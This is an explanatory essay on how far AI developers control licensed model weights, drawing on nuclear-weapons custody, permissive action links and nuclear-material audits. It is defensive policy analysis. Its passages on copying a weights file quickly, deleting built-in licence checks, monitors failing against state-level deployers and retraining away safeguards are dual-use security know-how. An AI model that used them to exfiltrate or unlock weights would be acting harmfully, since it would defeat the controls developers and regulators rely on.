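# Can an AI developer keep real control over model weights it has licensed to others?

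## What is licensed, and what control over it would mean

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who can read the file can copy the model and run it. Most customers of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have no access to that file. They send text to a remote computer and get text back. But developers also license their models to cloud companies, which run them and sell access to their own customers, and some developers let businesses and government bodies keep a copy on machines on their own premises. Any outside party that holds, hosts or resells a model under contract is a licensee. Once a licensee has the file, the developer's only control over it may be a signed agreement, and it is an open question how well that agreement would restrain a licensee that wanted to ignore it.

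### The file

Training a model means adjusting its billions or trillions of weights until it produces good outputs. Developers pay for enormous amounts of computing to produce these weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra; *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing closed models in the hundreds of millions. Using the finished weights is much cheaper, at under half a cent per thousand tokens by RAND's estimate (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief would need computers and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together, but RAND thinks a thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

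Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte, which fits on a drive that fits in a pocket. Network engineers count in bits, eight to the byte, so the file comes to 8 trillion bits. A link of 10 gigabits per second carries 10 billion bits each second. Divide, and the copy takes 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. (This assumes that nothing else uses the link and that the receiving disks keep up.)

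The file's large size does help a defender. If the server could send out only one megabyte a second, the same copy would take eleven and a half days, and RAND counts the size of frontier models as a reason why their theft is easier to monitor or prevent. But size helps only against someone who has to use the network. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies an attacker who has broken into a server remotely and must smuggle the weights out inside the model's responses to fake accounts. Its threat model deliberately excludes people who can walk up to the machine with a USB drive, and a licensee with its own server room employs several of them.

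### Three places to keep it

In the developer-hosted arrangement, the weights stay on the developer's machines. The familiar example is OpenAI's API, which lets outside programs send requests to its models. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI presented this as a security measure, saying that third parties get the API so that the weights "remain controlled". The people who can read the weights are the developer's staff with the right access and, if the developer rents its machines, potentially the company that owns them.

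Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon's cloud arm AWS sells access to other companies' models, is partner-hosted. According to the *Data protection* page of AWS's Bedrock documentation, AWS keeps a separate account for each developer in each region, which the Bedrock team owns and runs. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into the account. From then on, the developer has no access to the account, the logs, or customers' prompts and the answers. The engineers who run the accounts could therefore read the weights, unless some further protection stops them. The end customer could not, and the developer cannot inspect the copy that AWS holds.

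Customers can also license weights to hold themselves. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, gives the customer a licence key to a registry, from which the customer downloads a package containing the model. The key is needed only for the download. According to Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments*, the customer can then "re-tag and replicate this image anywhere you want", including on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the outside. The customer's administrators control every machine that holds the package, so they can copy it and, unless some protection is added, read the weights inside.

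Custody, meaning control over who can access the weights file, distinguishes these arrangements better than ownership of the hardware does. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* describes the same product running on a virtual private cloud, where the customer rents machines from a cloud company but administers them itself. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) distinguish a cloud provider's infrastructure from the customer's own, even when the customer buys through the provider. Some developers try to keep some custody on a customer's premises by using a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's owner. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* refers readers to training on protecting weights this way.

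Published open weights, which anyone can download, are at the far end. Mistral AI, a French developer, has released a model of this kind under a licence that withholds permission from any company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month, unless it buys a commercial licence. This revenue cap exists only in the licence text, and the file runs just as well for a company above it.

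Anyone who holds the whole program can remove a simple licence check built into it. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) considers the obvious design, in which the program runs the model only after verifying a signed permission. The holder can recover the original model by finding and deleting the line that verifies the permission.

### Nominal and effective control

Control is nominal if a contract or law assigns it but the other side could ignore it without being stopped. Cohere's *Client License Agreement*, which covers customers who buy through a reseller, is a good example. Cohere may revoke the licence. The customer may not pass the product on, modify it, reverse engineer it, or use it from China, Russia and several other countries. The customer fills in a usage report. Cohere may audit during business hours, with ten days' written notice, until one year after the contract ends.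 On request or when the contract ends, the customer must destroy, return or delete Cohere's confidential information, including the products themselves.

Mistral AI (2026) has similar terms for customers who run its products on their own infrastructure. Customers who have bought a limited amount of use must provide quarterly usage counts. Mistral can audit a customer at most once a year, with ten business days' notice, and the customer must destroy any unauthorised copies the audit finds. Customers must also notify Mistral immediately if anyone may have accessed the weights without permission.

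Nearly all of these terms depend on the customer to act. A terabyte copy takes thirteen minutes, so a licensee could make about a thousand in the ten days between the letter and the auditor's visit. It would gain more by using that time to move a copy it should not have.

Contracts still have value, because a bank with a reputation to protect and assets within a court's reach has reasons to comply even without technical controls. But those reasons depend on the bank's situation, which can change. Effective control is control that holds, to a stated degree and against a stated adversary, even if the licensee wants to break it. Stating the degree and the adversary makes a claim of control easier to test. Someone could check the claim that "an administrator at the customer's site cannot extract a usable copy in under a year", whereas "we control our weights" is close to untestable.

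Control also breaks down into five powers: to prevent copying, to limit use (which tasks, by whom, where), to see use, to withdraw use, and to trace and penalise a breach. The table shows how much of each a developer has by default, before anyone adds locks or special hardware.

| Where the weights sit | Prevent copying | Limit use | See use | Withdraw use | Trace and penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
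| Developer-hosted | Yes, as far as its own security holds | Yes | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes, from its own logs |
| Partner-hosted | Only through the partner | Partly, through the partner | Only what the partner passes on | Only through the partner | By contract, on the partner's records |
| Customer-held | No | By contract | By contract: reports and audits | By contract | By contract, if the breach comes to light |
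| Published open weights | No | Licence text only | No | No | A lawsuit, if the breach comes to light |

Anthropic can limit use of two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, on Bedrock without being able to see that use. It makes human review of prompts and answers a condition of access to both models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a Bedrock customer who refuses the review cannot call them. AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days and does any reviewing itself, and Anthropic does not receive the text.

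### Control against whom

Four adversaries matter for a licensed model, and the same safeguard can be strong against one and useless against another.

A rogue employee of the licensee has a login and a motive to misuse the weights, but no authority to do so. The licensee's management shares the developer's interest in stopping the employee, and ordinary measures such as access limits, logging and locked server rooms offer real protection. But the developer depends on the licensee to take these measures. Cohere's agreement, for example, makes the customer solely responsible for the security of its own environment.

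If management decides to keep an extra copy or run the model for a forbidden purpose, those measures offer no protection, because management controls them, including what the logs record and who reads them. The contract is what restrains management, since breaking it could lead to a lawsuit and the loss of the supplier.

The licensee's government can remove that restraint by ordering management to hand over the file. Cohere's confidentiality clause allows the customer to disclose what the law compels it to disclose. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and warns that organisations will have a much harder time in countries where the intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically. Its list of 38 ways to steal weights includes armed break-in and military takeover. If the licensee is itself a government body, management and government are the same adversary,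 and the courts are partly on its side.

A contract does not bind an outside thief, who has signed nothing, but it can require the licensee to report a leak, as Mistral AI's terms do. That duty is likely to work because the licensee is also a victim of the theft and gains little from silence except avoiding embarrassment. Thieves range from amateurs to national intelligence agencies, and RAND sorts them into five grades of capability. The 32 experts it interviewed largely agreed about what the weaker grades could do but disagreed much more about the stronger ones, so estimates of security against states are the least settled.

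*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms that monitor, verify or restrict a model while it runs, such as output filters, usage quotas and hardware attestation, against adversaries of three capability levels in four roles. It rates 13 of them adequate against a user of low capability. It rates none adequate against a deployer, meaning whoever operates the machines the model runs on, with the resources of a state. Seventeen are rated inadequate in that case and three partial.

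These are judgements based on documents, not tests. A second rater re-scored only seven of the mechanisms, and only for readiness, not for how they fared against each adversary. Still, Ansari's explanation for the collapse is hard to dispute. Filters, quotas and logs operate on a platform, so they no longer apply once a deployer runs the model on its own machines.

### The file and what it can do

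A developer could keep full control of its weights and still lose what makes them valuable. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, copies capability without copying weights, which is why Cohere bars its customers from using the answers they get to train language models. Know-how spreads even more easily. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design knowledge behind better models, which are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. A rival may also reach the same results on its own.

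Control of the weights is control of one finished product. It is worth having because anyone with the file can start using the model the same day, without finding the data, computing power and expertise needed to build a comparable one.

### Why developers want control and licensees resist it

Developers have a clear commercial motive to control their weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that anyone who steals the weights gets the result of the research without doing it. A paying customer can also use more than it bought if its copy is unmetered.

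The safety motive for controlling weights depends on where the safeguards are. *AI Security Priorities* notes that many of a deployed model's refusals and restrictions are in the weights themselves, so they travel with the file, but anyone who has the file can also retrain the model to remove them. Safeguards outside the weights, such as a separate filter or a ban on an abusive account, stay with the developer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had already counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two, but these findings are consistent if leaks are counted separately from thefts. A developer that licenses its models may be more likely to lose one through a leak than through theft.

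Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to protect them from unauthorised access, release or theft, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. A developer that gives a customer the weights of such a model presumably keeps this duty, even though the customer operates the machines.

Licensees have good reasons not to want the developer to host the model. A hospital or a bank may be unable to send its records to an outside server, and a company that wants to adapt a model to confidential material would rather do so in private. Cheng and colleagues add that the owner of a hosted model can filter what users send, alter what they get back or swap the model for another, all without their consent. Some of these customers are paying for a model whose use the developer cannot see. Cohere's sales page *Private deployments* promises "zero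 access to the data you process", and a developer that keeps that promise gives up its ability to see how the model is used.

Withdrawal is even more sensitive. To a licensee, a developer's power to switch off a model gives a supplier control over something the licensee's work has come to depend on, and a limit on use is the supplier's opinion about that work. A company may accept both for a good enough model, but defence ministries are less willing to. The limits a supplier may set were central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

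## The archives on American nuclear weapons held by NATO allies

In the late 1950s the United States began placing nuclear warheads with the armed forces of its NATO allies, who mounted them on their own aircraft and missiles. American law did not allow it to hand the weapons over, so on paper the warheads stayed in American custody, while allied soldiers guarded the bases, flew the planes and worked the launchers. A developer whose customer holds the weights is in a similar position, because it owns something dangerous that sits on someone else's premises. Declassified records show how much control American custody gave in practice at those bases, and what changed once officials decided to put coded locks on the weapons.

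### What the law required

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 barred any person or foreign government from possessing an American atomic weapon. When Defense Department officials asked Congress to relax the Act in 1958, they gave assurances that an American would hold each bomb's nuclear capsule, a removable core, until the President released it. Until then, the ally would have only the non-nuclear parts, which it could load onto its planes. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), a report by a State Department observer who later toured the bases, includes extracts from the testimony as an attachment. General Loper, who testified for the department, was speaking only of older bombs with removable capsules. Newer designs had the nuclear material sealed inside, so there was no capsule to withhold.

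NATO's heads of government agreed in December 1957 to keep stocks of American warheads in Europe. According to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), the host country was to provide storage sites and protect them against enemy troops and saboteurs. The United States was to supply the custodians and control the release of the weapons. The custody arrangements also had to keep the weapons ready for use at short notice, and this requirement caused most of the trouble.

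Pentagon officials preferred to hold back one essential part of every weapon. The warhead for the Honest John, a short-range rocket, could stay in storage until soldiers needed it. If troops had to fit the warhead early, the American custodian would keep the capsule or the plug that armed it. Some Nike Hercules air-defence missiles had to stand on their launchers with warheads attached, so the custodians kept the arming plugs and the motor igniters and controlled the firing console. The Pentagon used the same method at home. State National Guard units manned more than half of the active air defences of the continental United States, but they could not have custody of the warheads because their members did not work for the Defense Department. As late as 1969, a federal detachment at each of their sites controlled access to the arming plug.

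Removing a vital part did not work for the weapons that had to fire fastest. Officials judged that it would cause too long a delay in launching the Jupiter, an intermediate-range missile based in Italy and Turkey. To control the Jupiters, the United States therefore relied on an agreement between governments and on an American officer's control over the launch. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander decided to put allied strike aircraft on "quick reaction alert" as well, with two planes in each chosen squadron carrying complete nuclear weapons and ready to go in fifteen minutes.

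Officials and legislators disagreed about whether the United States still had custody of a bomb loaded on an allied plane. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw nuclear weapons, thought that the bomb was already in joint custody and that the law would have to change to permit this. Representative Chet Holifield, a senior member of the committee, would accept the arrangement while the plane was on the ground but thought American custody ended when it took off. The State and Defense Departments maintained that the United States had custody throughout.

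### The inspection of 1960

In November and December 1960, Holifield and four other members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases. He wrote to President Kennedy on 15 February 1961 that they had seen more than fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. In the letter, which is held among the committee's papers (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961), he warned of the danger of unauthorised use under what he called the "fictional" custody system.

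The subcommittee's report accused both departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act. Its members doubted that the "limited possession" exercised by American custodians at the alert sites satisfied the law. They also objected that nobody had told the committee about the alert decision until after the procedures took effect in July 1960. They set out six possibilities for the future:

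1. complete American possession and custody;
2. a return to separate American possession of the warhead or its nuclear component, away from the plane or missile, as Congress had expected in 1958;
3. continuation of the "fictional" arrangement, with elements of joint possession between the United States and the host country;
4. openly joint possession between the United States and NATO as a body, through multinational task forces;
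5. transfer of the weapons, or of control over them, to an independent NATO force;
6. transfer to individual countries, on terms that could differ from one to the next.

Taking the warheads back, or storing them apart from the planes, would have restored what Congress thought it had approved. Openly accepting joint possession would have meant changing the law to match what was already happening at the bases. Much of the committee's anger was at the existing practice of sharing possession of the warheads while legally calling it American custody. A developer would be doing much the same if it told a regulator that it controlled its weights while a customer's administrators were free to copy them.

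The best-known story about this tour concerns Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who advised the committee. Agnew recalled seeing a young American soldier in charge of nuclear bombs on West German aircraft and asking him what he would do if the pilots ran out and prepared to take off without permission. The soldier did not know, and Agnew told him to shoot the bombs. Garwin (2015), in *Harold M. Agnew*, credits Agnew with a leading part in the later work on weapon safety and use control.

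This story is an anecdote, which the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* traces to Agnew's recollection in a documentary about the weapons programme, made long after the event. The National Interest's *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun* adds that the soldier was alone. Records from 1962 support the setting but not the conversation. Holifield told a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that American custody at the bases had been "just a token", and that Agnew had then raised the idea of an electronic device with a master control in American hands. He wanted protection against seizure of the weapons, or what he called a "Colonel's Revolt". The State Department's observer, who visited a West German air base in April 1962, found one American with a pistol beside each armed plane.

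### What the observer saw in April 1962

The observer was travelling with a survey team of nine from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the warheads. The commission had doubts about security at the bases, and the team's main task was to check whether it was adequate. The team visited ten facilities in about two weeks. At the opening briefing in Paris, American officers stressed that the custodians, who carried pistols for their own protection, were not "guards". The allied unit at each base supplied the entire security force, from the men at the fence to a reserve of at least a battalion that was supposed to arrive within four hours.

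At a Jupiter launch position, three missiles stood upright with their warheads attached and their targets set, ready to launch within fifteen minutes. Two fences topped with barbed wire surrounded them. Soldiers of the host country controlled who came through the gate, and others patrolled inside, one for each missile. The only Americans on a normal shift were an air policeman, who kept the warheads under "surveillance" on foot, and an officer in the launch van, who wore the three keys needed to fuel and prepare the missiles. If the policeman noticed something wrong, he was to use only "passive" means. The Air Force was considering replacing him with an electronic sensor.

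The observer called American custody of the Jupiter warheads "essentially symbolic" because the Americans could not reach them without the host country's help. Each warhead sat on top of an upright missile, and the host country's troops controlled the equipment that lowered it. The Americans therefore could not remove or destroy the warheads if relations with the host went bad, which is when they would have wanted to. Even the official evacuation plan required forty-five hours and enough cargo planes from elsewhere in Europe. About two years earlier, the State Department had told the Soviet Union that American custody was "exclusive". The observer thought that an earlier Justice Department phrase, "joint custody", was more accurate.

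He did find one technical limit on the Jupiters: American officers at NATO headquarters calculated the targets, and he doubted that anybody at the site could aim a missile at something else. A host government, or a faction in a civil war, might launch a missile but could hardly use it against a target it chose. The strike aircraft and the Army's rockets had no such safeguard.

At the West German air base, the survey team could enter the alert area only because the German base commander had received permission from his superiors the day before. Each armed plane had an American custodian, and a German guard with a machine pistol stood almost beside him. The American could fire only to save his own life or if the Germans asked him to. A painted circle around each plane marked a zone that nobody was supposed to enter alone. The rule had originally meant that two Americans watched each other,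 but by 1962 it was the German guard who watched the American.

Unlike the Air Force, the Army kept its warheads in storage, apart from the rockets and howitzers that would fire them. Americans controlled the gate to the storage area, and the guards inside were authorized to use their weapons against anyone who tried to enter without permission, including allied soldiers. At one site the firing plugs were kept in a separate safe. But the Army required only a "Secret" clearance for its guards, where the Air Force required "Top Secret", and some guards arrived before their vetting was finished. The observer was more troubled by the Air Force's arrangement, in which thoroughly vetted custodians controlled very little.

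He also noticed that Americans at one Jupiter base strictly guarded the storage and maintenance area, although it rarely held a warhead and had nothing that could launch one. He wrote that American safeguards against use were "weakest where the danger is the greatest". The planners had good reasons for each step, since there was no time to open a vault if a missile had to launch in fifteen minutes. But American control fell as the weapon came closer to use. AI developers may face the same pressure from customers who want a model that starts instantly and runs without a connection or the supplier's approval.

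The observer thought that security at the Jupiter launch positions was well designed to prevent unauthorised access or use, except under a deliberate plan by the host nation or by local forces during a revolt. He also thought that anyone bent on disabling a missile would not find it too difficult. He worried most that an allied unit would deliberately seize or use a weapon too early, in a crisis between East and West over which the two governments disagreed. In his view, the allied forces could "easily help themselves" to the mounted weapons whenever they felt it necessary, and the United States had no effective overall plan to stop them. In the terms used above for licensed models, custody protected well against a thief or a rogue employee but poorly against the licensee's own management and government. The observer added that the Air Force's arrangements did more to protect design secrets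 from allies than to prevent allies from using the bombs, although unauthorised use would do much more harm than the loss of those secrets.

His remedies were mostly physical. Until the permissive links then in development were ready, he wanted the Air Force custodians to become real guards, and he wanted each alert aircraft fitted with a device, controlled only by Americans, that would prevent take-off. He suggested keeping the mounted weapons inside areas that only Americans controlled, and exchanging guards between allies so that no country's own soldiers would guard its access to the bomb. The equivalent for a model would be a host that neither the developer nor the licensee chose alone, and that had no interest in running the model.

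### The act-of-force test

The officials who accepted these arrangements had a definition of custody that went back to letters exchanged in February and April 1958 between the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, the Pentagon's channel to the commission. Custody required enough control over access that "it would take an act of force to obtain either weapons or information" without proper authority. The Defense Department's history lists this requirement among the established rules for warheads in Europe.

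The test is sensible because it depends on what a person would physically have to do rather than what he has promised. By 1962, though, the observer found that its meaning had weakened. At the Jupiter sites, the test seemed to be met if an ally would have to commit a "technical assault", such as stepping past an American who had no orders to stop him. Senator Wallace Bennett, who had been on the 1960 tour, later warned that local pressures could weaken custody until it existed almost only on paper.

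Nearly the same test applies to licensed weights. For each arrangement, the test is whether the licensee would have to break something to get a usable copy.

Cohere's private customers would not need force to copy the weights, because Cohere tells them they may replicate the package anywhere they like. An ordinary Amazon Bedrock customer would have to break into an account that AWS runs, which counts as force by any definition. An AWS engineer in charge of that account may need only the access that comes with the job. A trusted execution environment is meant to make force necessary even for the customer's own administrator, who would have to attack the processor to read the weights.

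The built-in licence check that Cheng and colleagues showed could be removed is comparable to the weakened version of the test. Deleting the check is deliberate and unauthorised, so it might count as a technical assault, but it takes no more force than walking past the air policeman. A developer that relied on such a check could truthfully say that misuse would require tampering.

Even the original wording doesn't specify how much force an intruder would need or who the intruder would be. One American with a pistol was a real obstacle to a lone intruder but almost none to an allied squadron acting on orders. The wording also treats weapons and information as separate targets, which made sense at a missile site. With a model, the information is the weapon, and copying the file leaves the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing. A version for weights would therefore have to cover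 reading the file as well as removing it. Like any claim of effective control, it would also have to state how much control it means and against whom, and rest on a protection that the licensee does not control.

### A lock and four purposes for it

The subcommittee's other recommendation was to put a lock in the weapon. A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters a code, and commanders can keep the code somewhere else. (The name took time to settle: Holifield was still calling it the "Prescribed Action Link" in September 1962.)

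Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, reviewed the available equipment in a memorandum of 29 May 1962, which survives with the President's order as the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). For aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles, the Atomic Energy Commission recommended an electromechanical lock that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. Some bombs could not easily be fitted with one, so as an interim measure a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner's programme did not yet have a device for the Davy Crockett missile, which posed a special problem because it was so small and likely to be so far forward.

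Before discussing cost, Wiesner asked what the lock was for. He listed four possible objectives and wrote that each was technically harder than the one before:

1. to stop a single mentally disturbed person from using a weapon;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to keep control when American or allied forces might use weapons without authority, in a period of high tension or in actual combat;
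4. to make sure that a weapon could not be used if an organised group or a foreign power took it by force.

Existing precautions already guarded against a disturbed individual, at least in part, and Wiesner thought the lock would add protection that was "probably decisive". He wrote that it would "certainly deter" military forces from unauthorised use in a crisis, which is a weaker claim, because a lock can deter people even if they could eventually break it. He did not think it could fully protect a seized weapon. That would take further development, so that the weapon destroyed itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. His review did not cover the legal question.

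He ranks the requirements of law and politics below control in a crisis. An arrangement might therefore meet the legal requirements and still fail when an ally and the United States disagreed. The order would be much the same for a licensed model: a disgruntled employee of the licensee, a regulator who wants to see that some control exists, a licensee under pressure to break the terms, and a hostile state that has the file and plenty of time. A safeguard designed to stop the employee may work well, but its developer should then claim only that it protects against that kind of threat.

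Wiesner offered the President five programmes of increasing size. The White House memorandum gives these estimates, which came from the Atomic Energy Commission:

| Programme | Weapons to receive locks | Completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert (four per squadron) | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied NATO forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
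| III | All weapons assigned to allied NATO forces, including the British ones | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | As III, plus American weapons committed and sent to NATO, except those on American delivery systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | As IV, plus the American weapons in Britain and those for naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

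The smallest programme covered the weapons that had alarmed the observer a month earlier and cost an eighth as much as the largest. More than half the cost of the largest programme, $13.2 million, would pay for locks on weapons that had been in American hands all along. Wiesner called the whole expense relatively small and said that the choice could be based on policy alone.

### The order, the objections and the delay

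Kennedy chose the largest programme. In National Security Action Memorandum 160, dated 6 June 1962, he committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons then in NATO commands or on their way there, whether for American or allied forces. He also called for urgent research into more advanced locks.

The military's main objection was that a locked weapon might not work when needed. Wiesner replied that the lock was simple and would not make the weapon less reliable. A weapon would be useless if the number to unlock it never arrived, but he called this a problem of communication and management. Commanders could hold the number at any level they chose. In an emergency they could release it to the American custodian at the base, and the weapon would then be exactly as ready, and under exactly as much control, as it was before the lock.

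That flexibility made the lock acceptable, but it also meant that the degree of control depended on where people kept the code. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) reports an extreme case in which strategic missiles based in the United States had coded controls by 1974, but with the launch code set to eight zeros. A developer makes the same choice if it gives a licensee an encrypted model and then stores the key on the licensee's server to avoid delays.

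General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and soon to become NATO's supreme commander, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1962 that communications between headquarters and units would be tenuous in a nuclear war. He warned that if an explosion destroyed a headquarters, American troops could be left with weapons that did not work, and that a lock that was "hurried through" could in effect disarm them. He accepted that the lock was useful in some places, but objected to putting it on weapons that were strictly in American custody, where no other nation could get at them.

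Holifield agreed with him, although his own subcommittee had recommended the locks. He said the executive had gone further than the committee anticipated, and he saw no need to delay weapons on American ships. He also had first-hand reason to worry about communications, because at one base the inspectors had found that the Americans relied on local commercial telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris.

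A locked weapon stays unusable until it receives a code, so if communications fail, the owner keeps control but the user cannot use the weapon. The objection to this was fair, and users will raise it against any lock that depends on a distant party. When a developer revokes a licence by letter, the model keeps running until somebody at the customer's end reads the letter and obeys it. A hospital or an army would have good reasons to prefer that arrangement, since a lost connection would not stop the model.

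Installation took far longer than Wiesner had planned. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a memorandum of March 1963 that gave the project the highest national priority. According to Bellovin, however, some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, ten years after the planned completion date. In 1981 half of the permissive action links in service were still mechanical combination locks, the type that Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap for certain bombs. Bellovin is a computer security researcher who had no clearance and worked from published and released material, so these dates are second-hand. He does not explain the delay, but he says that the military had strongly opposed the locks before Kennedy's order, partly because it resented the suggestion that it could not be trusted. In his account, the generals changed their minds because locked weapons could go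 closer to the front, since the Soviet army would gain less by capturing them. Developers could make a similar case to customers, since a supplier with a reliable lock could license models that it would otherwise keep in-house.

### The one path that every use must take

Bellovin was interested in these locks because, unlike ordinary computer security, they were reputed to be impossible to bypass. By his account, early versions could be bypassed with difficulty, and only the newest type appeared to prevent it. He acknowledged that he had learned nothing definite about how the locks worked inside. From the published literature on weapon safety, he inferred the design principle of finding the "One True Mandatory Path" and blocking it, and he recommended this principle to computer scientists.

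Older safeguards, such as fences and custodians, each protected one way of reaching the weapon, and the allied forces at the alert bases were already past all of them. But nobody can use a weapon without certain steps taking place inside it. A lock on one of those steps works equally well against a saboteur, a pilot and a general, however they got there and whoever owns the base. Bellovin added a second condition, that the vital secret must not be in the lock, so that someone who takes the lock apart learns how it works without learning the code.

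Every use of a model involves reading its weights and calculating with them, but any suitable program on any suitable machine can do the calculation. A usage meter, filter or licence check in the supplier's software affects only use through that software, and a licensee with readable weights can load them into something else. Because the weights themselves are the only thing common to every use, a lock that the licensee cannot bypass would have to make them unreadable or useless without a secret that the licensee does not have. Encrypted hardware and weight locks are two attempts at this.

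### Use without possession

Even with the lock installed, a host country's soldiers could control the gate, the aircraft and the ground on which the weapon stood. If they seized a bomb, they would have its nuclear material and could study its design for as long as they held it, but they would lack the code needed to make it work. The lock thus gave the United States two of the five powers that a developer might want over its weights. It limited use to occasions when someone with the code agreed, and it let Washington withdraw use by withholding the code. It did not stop anyone from taking a weapon, and Wiesner had been clear that it was not enough against a determined force that had seized one.

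This was still a large gain for the problem the observer had described. He feared that an allied commander in a crisis would use a bomb within hours, and a lock that took a long time to defeat would be adequate against that. Delay helps less with a stolen model, which is still worth having a month or a year later.

The lock also left the legal dispute unsettled. In September 1962, three months after Kennedy's order, Holifield told Lemnitzer that possession of some weapons had in effect already passed to the allies, and that most members of Congress still believed the law was being followed.

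## Audits of nuclear material and arms after transfer

Most of the nuclear fuel and weapons that the United States sends abroad have no coded lock, so American officials depend on records, counts and visits to check whether recipients are keeping their promises. An audit cannot physically stop a recipient from breaking them, but it can expose the breach afterwards, and a recipient that expects exposure may not try. This works only if the auditor can detect that something is missing.

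### Balancing the books of a nuclear plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world. Countries that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to it. Each plant records what enters and leaves, and periodically takes stock. Inspectors then count items, weigh containers, analyse samples and compare the results with the declaration, using a simple equation:

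material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The 3 kg may be stuck in the pipes, it may be a measurement error, or someone may have taken it.

The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium containing at least 20 percent of that isotope). The agency also aims to discover a diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, of either material in used reactor fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. These times roughly match how long a country would need to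 turn each material into a weapon.

Accountancy works best on whole objects such as fuel rods, which inspectors can count and where the number missing should be exactly zero. It is much weaker in a plant that dissolves fuel and handles plutonium as liquid and powder. If 8,000 kg of plutonium passes through in a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals.

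IAEA inspectors do not track which country supplied which material, and the agency keeps its findings confidential unless the parties agree otherwise. A supplier that wants to know where its material is therefore has to keep its own accounts.

### American uranium overseas

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined those accounts. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) covers the 27 agreements under which the United States was exporting nuclear material for civilian use. Partners promised to use the material peacefully, protect it, and get American consent before transferring, enriching or reprocessing it. If a partner without nuclear weapons exploded a nuclear device or ended its IAEA safeguards, the United States could demand the material back.

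Nearly all the agreements also entitled the United States to an inventory on request, but officials had never systematically asked for one. They compared records every year with five partners, but went through the stock facility by facility with only one of them. The annual report for Japan ran to 69 pages, while the one for Euratom, which covered 27 European countries, was a single page. The government's database recorded exports accurately, but its managers told GAO that it should not be used to estimate what was still abroad.

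In 1992 Congress ordered the agencies to report where American highly enriched uranium was. They estimated that 17,500 kg remained overseas and verified the location of 1,160 kg, less than 7 percent. Their estimates matched the partners' figures in 22 cases and differed in six, and in eight the partner did not reply in time. The agencies had only 90 days, and officials later said that more than 10 tonnes was believed to be in well-protected reactor fuel in Germany, France and Japan, so the unverified uranium was not necessarily missing. But the agencies never finished reconciling the figures. Even at the lowest enrichment that counts as "highly enriched", the unverified uranium contained over 130 significant quantities, so the loss of one would not have shown in these records.

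The agreements gave American officials no right to inspect a site's security in person, so they visited when the host allowed it. They made 55 visits from 1994 to 2010. Sites met the international guidelines on 27 of these visits and fell short on 21. The results of the other seven are unknown, because the team could not assess the site or the paperwork was missing. After 13 of the 21 visits where sites fell short, the Americans took five years or longer to return.

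Some visits helped. One government responded with a new protection plan, and GAO's staff saw fences going up. At another site, however, local staff called the American visit a "tour", and the supervisor of a third site rejected the team's criticism, saying that security was a matter of national sovereignty.

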